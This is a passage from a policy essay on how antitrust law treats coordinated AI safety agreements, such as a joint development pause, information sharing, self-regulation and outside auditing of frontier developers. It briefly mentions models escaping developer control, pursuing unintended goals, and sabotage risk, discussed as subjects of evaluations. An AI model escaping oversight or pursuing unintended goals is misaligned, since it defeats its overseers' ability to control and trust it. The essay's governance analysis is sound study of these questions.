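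In 2020 the government used section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of masks and other medical goods during the pandemic. An agreement to supply less of something would be an unusual use of the section, though officials might argue that withholding a dangerous model serves national defense. But developers could not start the process themselves, and the administration has dismissed their request for a broad exemption.

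### A supervised self-regulator

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. Brokers that deal with the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can hear appeals against its penalties. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months to come into effect.

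Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a similar agency for AI and require every company above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join a self-regulator. The Frontier Model Forum would become that self-regulator. If a new model scored too high on a test for biological risks, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it, and the Forum could suspend the model if the developer skipped them. The public could comment on major rules before they took effect. Because every large developer would have to follow the rules, none could gain by cutting its safety work.

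Thomas thinks that established developers could not entrench themselves much this way, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. This argument addresses the cost of compliance but not who controls the rules. Every member would have a seat on the board, so a developer's rivals would help write the rules for its models, much as a vice president of McDonnell & Miller helped interpret the boiler code for Hydrolevel's device. The Forum is also an awkward starting point because its members include no startups and not SpaceXAI.

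The financial model has failed in this way before. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading stocks. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which had not stopped the practice. They later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. FINRA's board now has an independent majority, and an AI self-regulator with only about a dozen members would need one even more.

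### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt a coordinated pause from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, and two representatives led a matching bill in the House. The exemption would cover companies that share information about certain AI risks or agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce them. Those risks are theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with making weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement and unauthorized access.

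Under the bill, companies that agree on a delay must first tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict, but they need not wait for an answer. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and "for the exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill treats the purpose as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other purpose.

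These conditions depend heavily on motive, which is a poor way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. A developer that fears a catastrophe but also expects a pause to help its profits might fail the test, even if the pause is badly needed. Developers that sincerely overestimate a danger might pass even if their pause is much longer than necessary. The attorney general could then stop them only by showing that the pause was likely to increase the listed risks overall, not by showing that it harmed customers. The bill also does not require the companies to choose the least restrictive measure, let other developers join, or set an end date.

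The bill's ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the part about sharing information. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, mentions the ban but not that limit. A court would almost certainly reject an agreement on prices anyway, because safety would not be its only purpose. Developers that agreed to a pause could more plausibly claim that safety was their only purpose in jointly refusing to deal with a developer that would not join.

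Just Security describes abuse as highly unlikely under these safeguards. The burden of proof does deter abuse, because companies that fail to meet it face triple damages. But it works only if someone knows enough to sue, and the bill requires the government to keep the companies' notices from the public. Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed description of a danger could help an attacker. But customers and excluded developers need to know how long a pause lasts and who is taking part, and those details would rarely help an attacker.

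Google and the advocacy group Encode AI support the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What the 2026 comments asked for

The agencies' inquiry drew proposals for narrower protection. None of the six commenters in the table below represents consumers. CCIA, which filed *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026), most directly represents companies that would use a safe harbor, since its members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Andreessen Horowitz speaks for startups, although it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. The other four are research or advocacy groups that generally prefer markets to regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute hopes that a safe harbor would reduce the need for regulation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) receives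 funding from large technology companies. ICLE takes a law-and-economics approach and worries about deterring useful cooperation. Abbott, a former FTC general counsel now at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, wrote *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026).

| Commenter | Would protect | Would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Cooperation on AI safety and security, from unreliable answers to cyberattacks | The same agreements as Abbott |
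| ICLE | Companies with up to 20 percent of a market, or 25 percent for research; sharing of cyber threats and some data at any size | Agreements illegal per se; current prices, output and business plans |
| ITIF | Companies with up to 20 percent of a market; most joint research; sharing of older, combined data | Exchanges of sensitive business information |
| Abbott | Joint research, data centers, standards and safety testing, sharing for privacy and security | Bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers; unjustified exclusion |
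| CCIA | Research before products reach the market, if members hold a limited share of research capacity | Coordination on prices, output or customers |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Joint testing, open standards, warnings about misuse, resources that startups share | Companies with market power in concentrated industries; plans for price, output or innovation |

None of these proposals would protect a coordinated pause. Most exclude agreements on output, and ITIF does not discuss AI safety agreements. But the comment period closed four months before AI leaders called for a joint slowdown, so the commenters were not responding to that idea.

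The commenters disagree more about whether a safe harbor should cover large companies. Andreessen Horowitz would limit it to smaller companies and leave large ones under the ordinary rule of reason, because an agreement among companies without market power can rarely do much harm. The argument is sound, and it also suits the startups the firm invests in. But the most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the largest developers, and a safe harbor that excludes those developers would do little to speed up warnings about those capabilities.

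ICLE's approach to sharing data is more promising. It would protect companies of any size if an independent body runs the exchange, the data are combined or anonymous, nobody shares current business plans, and others can take part on equal terms. These conditions limit the harm that even large companies can do. Reports of dangerous flaws would need an exception to the rule on combined data, because engineers can't work out what to fix from a combined statistic.

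### The case against an exemption

Past exemptions are a reason for caution, because some long outlasted the problem that led to them. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to insurance. The next year Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which suspended most of the antitrust laws for insurers until 1948 and afterwards exempted them wherever states regulated the business. States quickly passed the necessary laws. Insurers had a reasonable argument for pooling data, since a small company cannot estimate risks well from its own claims alone. But the exemption also protected agreements on rates, which pooling data did not require. Congress waited until 2021 to remove most of the exemption for health insurance, and other insurers still have it.

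Railroads obtained a similar exemption in 1948, when Congress overrode President Truman's veto to let them agree on rates under the supervision of the Interstate Commerce Commission. A 1980 law sharply restricted the practice. Inflation-adjusted rail rates then fell steeply, but the law also gave railroads much more freedom to compete and cut costs, so the restriction does not explain the whole drop. Government supervision did not stop either industry from setting prices together for decades.

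The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created to review the antitrust laws, reported in 2007 that exemptions from those laws usually benefit a small group while their costs spread across many consumers, who have little reason to organize against them. It recommended granting an exemption only if the conduct would otherwise risk antitrust liability and is necessary for a specific goal that matters more than competition. It also recommended that exemptions be narrow and end on a set date.

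An exemption for sharing technical warnings about AI would be popular, but it is hardly necessary under the commission's test because such sharing is mostly legal already. A coordinated pause probably does need an exemption, and preventing a catastrophe could matter more than competition.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked in November 2026 opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One thought a business review letter would suit the problem well. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it as technology changes, whereas a statute may preserve a rule that no longer makes sense. A third rejected both an exemption and guidance and wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that developers had shown they would not put safety first.

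The survey is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names. It also offered "exemption or guidance" as a single option, although the answers show that many experts see a large difference between the two. The experts' reasons are more useful than the count of how many held each view, and those reasons apply better to safety standards and testing than to a pause.

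Other critics doubt the developers' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller, an antitrust lawyer, makes a more practical objection in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests.

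### What guidance cannot do

Guidance cannot stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing, and it cannot overrule *Professional Engineers*. A review letter could even help plaintiffs, because the companies would have described their agreement in the request. The agencies can also easily withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024.

A good policy would treat warnings, joint tests and minimum standards differently from agreements to limit output. Guidance and timely review letters are probably enough for the first group, where the legal risk is already modest. If companies still hesitate, Congress could protect the sharing of technical warnings without protecting any limit on output.

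A pause that companies agree on among themselves needs a statute to protect it from antitrust law. Lawmakers could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the pause themselves, but they may not act in time or know where to set the limit. If they let developers set it, they could borrow the main safeguard of section 708 and require the attorney general to find that no less restrictive agreement would do. Such a finding takes time, and a danger discovered during training may require a faster response. The statute could let a pause begin as soon as the companies notify the government, protect it for 30 days, and require the finding for anything longer.

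## Tests of an agreement's terms

Anyone with access to an agreement can check what it limits, who can join, who bears the cost, and whether a member may be safer than the agreement requires. Good terms alone don't show that an agreement is not a cartel, since the detergent makers fixed prices under a published program that never mentioned them. Bad terms are stronger evidence, because companies write agreements with lawyers' help and seldom include a clause by accident that restrains more than the danger calls for.

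### What the agreement limits

A well-drafted limit names a danger and a measurable threshold, and it does not restrict prices, customers, hiring or product plans. Suppose one group of developers agrees not to release any model that, in an outside assessor's test, lets untrained people complete more than a fifth of the steps in making a pathogen, and another group agrees to moderate its capability gains until society is ready. An outsider can tell when the first limit applies, and a developer can release its model once better safeguards bring the result below the threshold. The second limit lasts until the members themselves decide that society is ready.

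California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is an example of how to define a danger. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. But the law leaves large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a joint agreement would have to add those thresholds.

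The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information does fairly well on this test. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The last category includes a model's ability to act autonomously, which customers pay for. A report that an unreleased model has become much better at working alone therefore gives other developers advance knowledge of a rival's product as well as a safety warning. Outsiders can check the categories, but they can't check whether any rule keeps release dates out of the reports.

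ICLE notes that some members also use the Forum to share information about distillation. This sharing serves their commercial interests as well as safety. An agreement would more clearly pass the test if it covered copying that removes safeguards but not copying that merely lets someone undercut the members' prices.

Some limits cannot work without commercial data. If developers agree to cap the computing power they use for training, someone has to know how much each one uses. US agencies once had a safe harbor for hospitals and other health-care businesses that compared commercial data. According to ICLE, an independent party had to collect the figures, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25 percent. The businesses could see only combined results. Monitoring a cap on computing power would not meet those conditions,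 because combined figures more than three months old cannot show which developer is exceeding the cap now. But an auditor could check each developer's current figures and tell the developers only whether all of them had complied.

A limit can address a real danger and still restrict too much, so an observer should also ask whether a narrower limit would be enough. American Airlines and JetBlue lost a court case over their joint venture partly because they could have achieved its claimed benefits by less restrictive means, as ICLE recounts. For a dangerous model, the options include blocking certain answers, selling only to vetted customers, delaying release and stopping training. Developers that choose to stop training should be able to explain why delaying release would not be enough, for example because someone might steal the model or it might escape their control before release.

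A cartel could make its agreement look narrow by choosing a test that tracks general ability. If every stronger model scores higher on a biology exam, capping the score also caps the quality of the models. One way to detect this is to ask whether a more capable model with excellent safeguards could ever meet the agreement's terms. If it could not, the members should have to explain what the safeguards fail to prevent.

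Honest developers may also fail the scope test, especially if they fear a danger that nobody can yet measure. For example, no accepted test measures how likely a model is to escape human control. Developers worried about that might choose a broad limit on computing power because outsiders can check it, even though it would also stop harmless models. A broad limit is weaker evidence of a cartel if its backers can say which dangers a narrower one would miss. A clause against hiring one another's researchers is harder to excuse, because confidentiality agreements can protect dangerous knowledge without preventing anyone from changing jobs.

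### Who can join

A group passes the membership test if its entry criteria are objective, someone other than the applicant's competitors applies them, a rejected company can appeal, and newcomers join on the same terms as founders. The Associated Press, a cooperative through which American newspapers share news, once failed nearly all of these conditions. Its members published more than 1,200 newspapers, and its by-laws barred them from supplying news to non-members.

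According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), AP's board could admit a newspaper without charge if it competed with no existing member. If a competing member objected, the newspaper had to win a majority vote of the members, give up any exclusive rights to other news services, and pay 10 percent of the regular fees AP had collected from members in the same field since October 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, the payment came to more than $1.4 million.

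AP had softened its rules several times under legal pressure. Members could originally veto a competitor's admission outright. After an Illinois court ruled against that, AP reorganized in New York and replaced the veto with a right to protest, which could be overruled only by a vote of four-fifths of the whole membership. AP adopted the version with a majority vote and a fee in 1942, after complaints led the Justice Department to investigate. The wording became more open each time, but a competitor's objection still made it much harder to join.

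The U.S. Supreme Court held that AP's by-laws were illegal on their face, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies and some had managed without AP. The remedy is useful for AI because it did not force AP to accept everyone. The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al* let AP restrict admission if members that competed with an applicant had no power to set or waive conditions for it, and if the by-laws declared that AP would ignore the effect of admission on competition. A group of AI developers could adopt both rules almost word for word.

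Forty years later, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient toward a smaller group. About 100 office-supply retailers bought their stock through a cooperative, which in 1978 expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices as members but lost its share of the profits. In its last year as a member, that share was about $10,000, and Pacific's sales were about $7.6 million.

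The U.S. Supreme Court held that such an expulsion is illegal per se only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something companies need to compete. The lack of a hearing did not change this, but it still matters to outside observers. The cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, while Pacific said the other retailers were punishing it for also selling wholesale. Without a record of reasons, outsiders could not tell which was true.

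The Forum's rules are much more open than AP's were, but they leave important questions unanswered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three criteria:

- An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
- It must have a record of safety work, including published guidelines, support for outside research, and reviews that can delay or suspend a model.
- It must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

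The ability criterion is fairly objective. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer several months behind the leaders can therefore qualify, and the standard rises as the technology improves. The safety criterion leaves more room for judgment. It also requires applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose both public safety and societal risks. A company with excellent safeguards but a more optimistic view of AI would have to change its public statements to qualify.

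The published criteria do not give the amount of the fee, set a deadline for a decision, provide for an appeal or identify who decides. The Forum's operating board is made up of members' representatives, so if the board rules on applications, every applicant's competitors will decide whether to admit it, as happened to newspapers that applied to join AP.

The Frontier Model Forum's conduct is somewhat reassuring. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, less than a year after the Forum's launch, but admitting two of the world's largest technology companies is weak evidence that a start-up could get in. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with frontier companies that were not members.

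Exclusion from the Forum probably does limited harm today, because a developer can find many flaws in its own models without the Forum's help. But if Congress made the Forum an official self-regulator, as Thomas proposes, a developer would need membership to do business, and informal admission rules would no longer be acceptable.

Incumbents could fake open membership by writing objective criteria that only they can meet. For example, a rule that members must have run safety reviews of frontier models for three years would be precise and public, but no new company could meet it. Requiring proof that a company's reviews work would serve safety better. A genuine safety group may also fail the membership test. Two developers that discover a serious flaw may need to work on it immediately, before they can write admission rules or check whether a third developer can keep the flaw secret.

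Open membership is no defense against a charge of output restriction. A cartel trying to reduce supply wants every seller to join, because outsiders could take its customers. A pause signed by every frontier developer in the world would pass the membership test but leave customers with no alternative supplier.

### Excluding companies for what they do or who they are

A rule excludes by conduct if a company can satisfy it by behaving differently, for instance by protecting its models better against theft. It excludes by identity if nothing the company does would satisfy it. Conduct rules are easier to defend because they give outsiders a reason to become safer. The distinction is difficult to apply to two kinds of developer.

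A group of US developers might exclude Chinese companies because China's government could require them to hand over any sensitive reports they received, and a company cannot credibly promise to defy its own government. But excluding every Chinese developer would also keep some of the US developers' strongest competitors out of any body whose approval customers come to expect. It would weaken a pause too, since the excluded companies could continue development.

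The group could let a Chinese developer accept the same limit and inspections without receiving the sensitive reports. If the US members refused that arrangement, fear of leaks would not explain their refusal, though they might have another good reason, such as doubts that inspectors could work freely in China.

A group whose members share little sensitive information need not restrict membership by nationality. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which supports open standards for AI agents, has more than 300 members, including the Chinese company Ant Group. This is little evidence of whether developers could share reports on biological weapons as widely.

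A rule about conduct can exclude some developers from an agreement. Suppose the agreement requires every member to be able to withdraw a model after release. Open-weight developers cannot comply, because they publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a model, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Developers that sell access to closed models would profit from the rule, since free models compete with theirs.

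The requirement to be able to withdraw a model should apply only above a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Being unable to recall published weights is a strong reason not to publish those of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it is no reason to withhold those of a model well below that level. The Forum, at least, does not exclude developers just for publishing weights, since Meta was publishing those of its Llama models when it joined.

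A group with open membership can maintain high standards if it admits every company that meets a demanding standard and removes any that stops meeting it. Responsible Care's poor record on pollution seems to support the common objection that open membership weakens standards, but that program also had no sanctions. The power to expel members can also be too broad. AP's members could expel a newspaper for any reason they considered harmful to the association, with no right of appeal.

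The objection is stronger when it concerns secrets. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking a dangerous report. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 11 percent with six members and about 45 percent with 30. A group therefore has good reason to restrict access to its most dangerous reports, even if it lets any qualified company adopt its standards and use its tests.

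### Who pays

An agreement passes the burden test if its costs rise with a company's size and the danger of its models, and if its strongest members give up at least as much as their challengers. The same cost can burden a small company far more than a large one, as when the $50 million test closed the smaller developer in the earlier example. Andreessen Horowitz adds that start-ups may abandon a useful project rather than pay lawyers to work out whether it is legal.

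Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller companies by setting thresholds, usually based on money or on the number of calculations used in training:

| Law | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models that cost over $5 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models |
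| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Any company that provides such a model, whatever its revenue |

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. In the law, the legislature says it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also warns that their models may become dangerous later.

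New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers brought its definition of covered models into line with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original test for large developers, described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, was based on spending on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers replaced it with a test based on revenue.

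The change shows how a fair burden can conflict with safety. A start-up might have raised billions of dollars, spent $300 million training a frontier model, and sold almost nothing. It would have been a large developer under New York's original test but is not one under the final test. That makes it easier for the start-up to compete with Google, but its model may be just as dangerous as Google's. Investors who can pay for the training can probably pay for safety tests too, so spending seems a better measure than revenue of what a frontier developer can afford.

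A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also becomes less suitable over time. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. By then the leaders would be training much larger models, and the threshold would cover many companies far behind them. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. A private agreement needs a similar review, preferably by someone other than its members, who could leave an outdated threshold in place because it burdens their challengers.

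Fines and fees can also take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. New York lawmakers cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold but only 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, according to BillTrack50. If the members of a private group split the cost of its auditor equally, the smallest member would pay the highest percentage of its revenue.

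The main drawback of a pause or a slowdown is lost progress, and who loses it depends on the form of the limit. For illustration, suppose a single score measures capability. The leader's best model scores 100, a follower's scores 80, and each developer could raise its score by 20 percent a year. They could agree either to limit growth to 10 percent a year or to stop at a score of 120.

| | Leader, 10 percent limit | Follower, 10 percent limit | Leader, ceiling of 120 | Follower, ceiling of 120 |
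|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| After 1 year | 110 | 88 | 120 | 96 |
| After 2 years | 121 | 97 | 120 | 115 |
| After 3 years | 133 | 106 | 120 | 120 |

The percentage limit guarantees the leader's position, although it sounds fair because it is the same for both developers. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 27. The follower loses most if it had been improving faster than the leader. At growth rates of 30 percent a year for the follower and 20 percent for the leader, the follower would have moved ahead in the third year, but it never does if both grow at the 10 percent limit. Under the ceiling, the follower catches up within three years and the leader gives up its advantage.

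The two limits also differ in safety. If models become dangerous above 120, the ceiling keeps both developers' models below that level for as long as it lasts, while the percentage limit only delays the leader from passing it by about 11 months. But if the danger begins at 110, the percentage limit is safer for the first year, and the ceiling eventually leaves two developers with dangerous models. The members therefore have to say where they think the danger begins before anyone can judge which limit is safer.

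A leader could turn a ceiling to its advantage by exempting existing models. If the ceiling were 90, the leader could keep selling its existing model at 100 while the follower could never exceed 90. Incumbents can abuse size thresholds in a similar way, by giving small companies a generous exemption that ends just below the size at which a challenger would start to take their customers.

An unequal burden does not prove that an agreement is a cartel. A leader may refuse to sign anything that lets its rivals catch up, and a percentage limit that it accepts may be safer than a ceiling that it rejects. The follower may also have weaker safeguards, so that even a fair agreement would burden it more. Followers also have a selfish reason to prefer a ceiling, which would let them catch up. The form of a limit is the strongest evidence of a cartel when the leader has turned down an alternative that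 was at least as safe and would have let others catch up.

### Whether members can be safer than the agreement requires

A safety agreement should let each member run more tests, delay a model for longer or build stronger safeguards than the others, and tell customers that it has done so. The German carmakers' agreement failed this test because it discouraged each of them from cleaning exhaust better than the others. SB 53 passes because it encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice on disclosure. The EU's conditions for sustainability standards also pass.

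American enforcers have looked for similar freedom in other joint projects. In 2020 the Justice Department reviewed Avanci, a platform that licenses many companies' 5G patents together, and concluded it was unlikely to harm competition. According to ICLE, one key safeguard was that the companies could still license their patents on their own.

An agreement could leave developers free to exceed its safety requirements but remove their reason to do so. For example, developers might agree not to compare their safety records in public, supposedly to prevent misleading advertisements. A developer that spent an extra $20 million on testing could then win no customers by doing so, and would probably stop. Requiring an outside assessor to check such comparisons would prevent misleading claims without removing the incentive to do more testing.

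A genuine safety agreement may need to limit what members publish. A full set of questions for testing whether a model can help make a weapon could also teach someone how to make that weapon. Members can reasonably agree to keep the questions secret, provided each remains free to write harder ones and announce its results.

Almost any coordinated pause passes this test, because each member is free to pause for longer than the others, but the pause still harms customers by preventing any member from resuming early.

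## Tests of how an agreement is run

Companies can sign good terms and then ignore them, or use their safety meetings to discuss prices, so an observer has to keep watching after an agreement takes effect. How much the observer can learn depends on what the members disclose and whom they allow to check it. If the members keep the agreement going after the reason for it has gone, that may also suggest a cartel.

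### What members disclose, and to whom

An agreement passes the disclosure test if its members hide only information that would help someone cause harm or would reveal one company's business plans to another. The detergent makers did the reverse, telling one another about prices and promotions while telling customers nothing. In a genuine safety group, a regulator or a cleared auditor (an outsider with permission to see secret material) can read what neither the public nor rivals should see:

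| Information | Public | Regulator or cleared auditor | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, terms, fees and end date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions, reasons, votes and dissent | Yes, without technical details of the danger | In full | Yes |
| Minutes | After a delay, with the same details removed | In full, at once | Yes |
| How to reproduce a dangerous capability | No | Yes | Only those that need it to fix a flaw |
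| A member's release dates, prices and computing power | No | As needed to check compliance | No |

Publishing more information can make it easier for competitors to coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping to help buyers. Within a year average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent, probably because each company could now see when a rival gave a discount. If AI developers had to publish the release dates they were considering, they could coordinate those dates much as the airlines allegedly coordinated fares.

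Records of dissent are especially useful. If one member proposed delaying a model's release and the majority chose to stop training instead, the majority's recorded reasons would show whether it seriously considered the narrower limit. Members can fake such a record by settling everything beforehand and writing harmless minutes. An auditor who can read their messages and interview their staff is more likely to notice.

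A genuine safety group may fail the disclosure test for a while. If several developers' models share a flaw, even announcing an emergency meeting could send attackers looking for it. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. If AI developers adopted a similar rule, an observer would have reason to be suspicious only if they kept the matter secret after the flaw was repaired.

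The US government's framework for reviewing frontier models does badly on this test. President Trump ordered officials to create it in June 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to it at the White House on August 4. Developers can choose to give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the terms. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase had a clear definition. The public does not know the thresholds, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the strongest models.

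Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the thresholds too, since a developer could train a model to score just below them. That does not justify hiding the agreement's other terms, because the companies at the meeting already know them and could exploit them anyway. Publishing the names of the trusted partners would not help anyone build a weapon, and it would show who gets early access to a powerful model, which is commercially valuable.

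According to Nolan, smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has approved. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which could also help their developers by sparing them a review. Because the framework's terms are secret, outsiders can't tell which effect is likely to be larger. The secrecy would also make collusion or favoritism harder to detect, though it is not evidence of collusion, because the government decided on it.

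### What a cleared auditor can add

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, show how much an auditor can tell the public about secret evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

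Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a legitimate reason, because a safety advocate would worry that rivals who learned Anthropic's methods might advance faster. Members of a cartel would also usually want to show one another more of their data. But the redactions protect Anthropic's lead too, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose mattered more for a given passage. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

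An auditor who has seen secret evidence can tell the public which conclusion it supports. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public still could not see the data, but it learned that the estimated speedup was close to 2.

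Developers can abuse redaction by labeling commercial secrets as dangerous knowledge. California's SB 53 discourages this by requiring large developers to describe, as far as they safely can, what they removed from their published safety documents and why, and to keep the full version for five years. An auditor can also judge the redactions, as the evaluators did in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) after Anthropic gave them an unredacted copy. A group of developers could go further and let the auditor settle disputes about what to publish.

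### Who does the checking

An outside check is most useful when the members cannot choose, dismiss or silence the person doing it. One new form is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). They are supposed to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training and its finished models. They would be well placed to check a slowdown, because someone who tests only released models might never learn of a secret training run. In October, six METR employees started work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The White House accord that Anthropic signed also includes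 a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But METR lacks bank supervisors' authority to demand records, order changes and stay without the bank's consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

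METR's record suggests that it can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, though Gyges concludes that it cannot. In May METR (2026) stated publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR's later reviews were also critical. We would expect an evaluator afraid of losing access to soften such findings. Still, outsiders cannot know what METR might have written with more secure access. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which each company could withdraw at any point. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the need for good relations with the companies influenced the process.

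*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators. A law could stop a developer from ending the arrangement when it disliked the evaluators' findings. But legal authority does not guarantee that problems get fixed, even in banking. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

An evaluator who sees only what a company has written about itself is in a weaker position. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. Their best guess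 was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

Few redactions don't show that a check was strong, because a company that shows an evaluator almost nothing will have little to redact. The October review had no redactions and the November assessment had many, but the November assessment was the stronger check because its evaluators saw much more.

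### Who controls publication and pay

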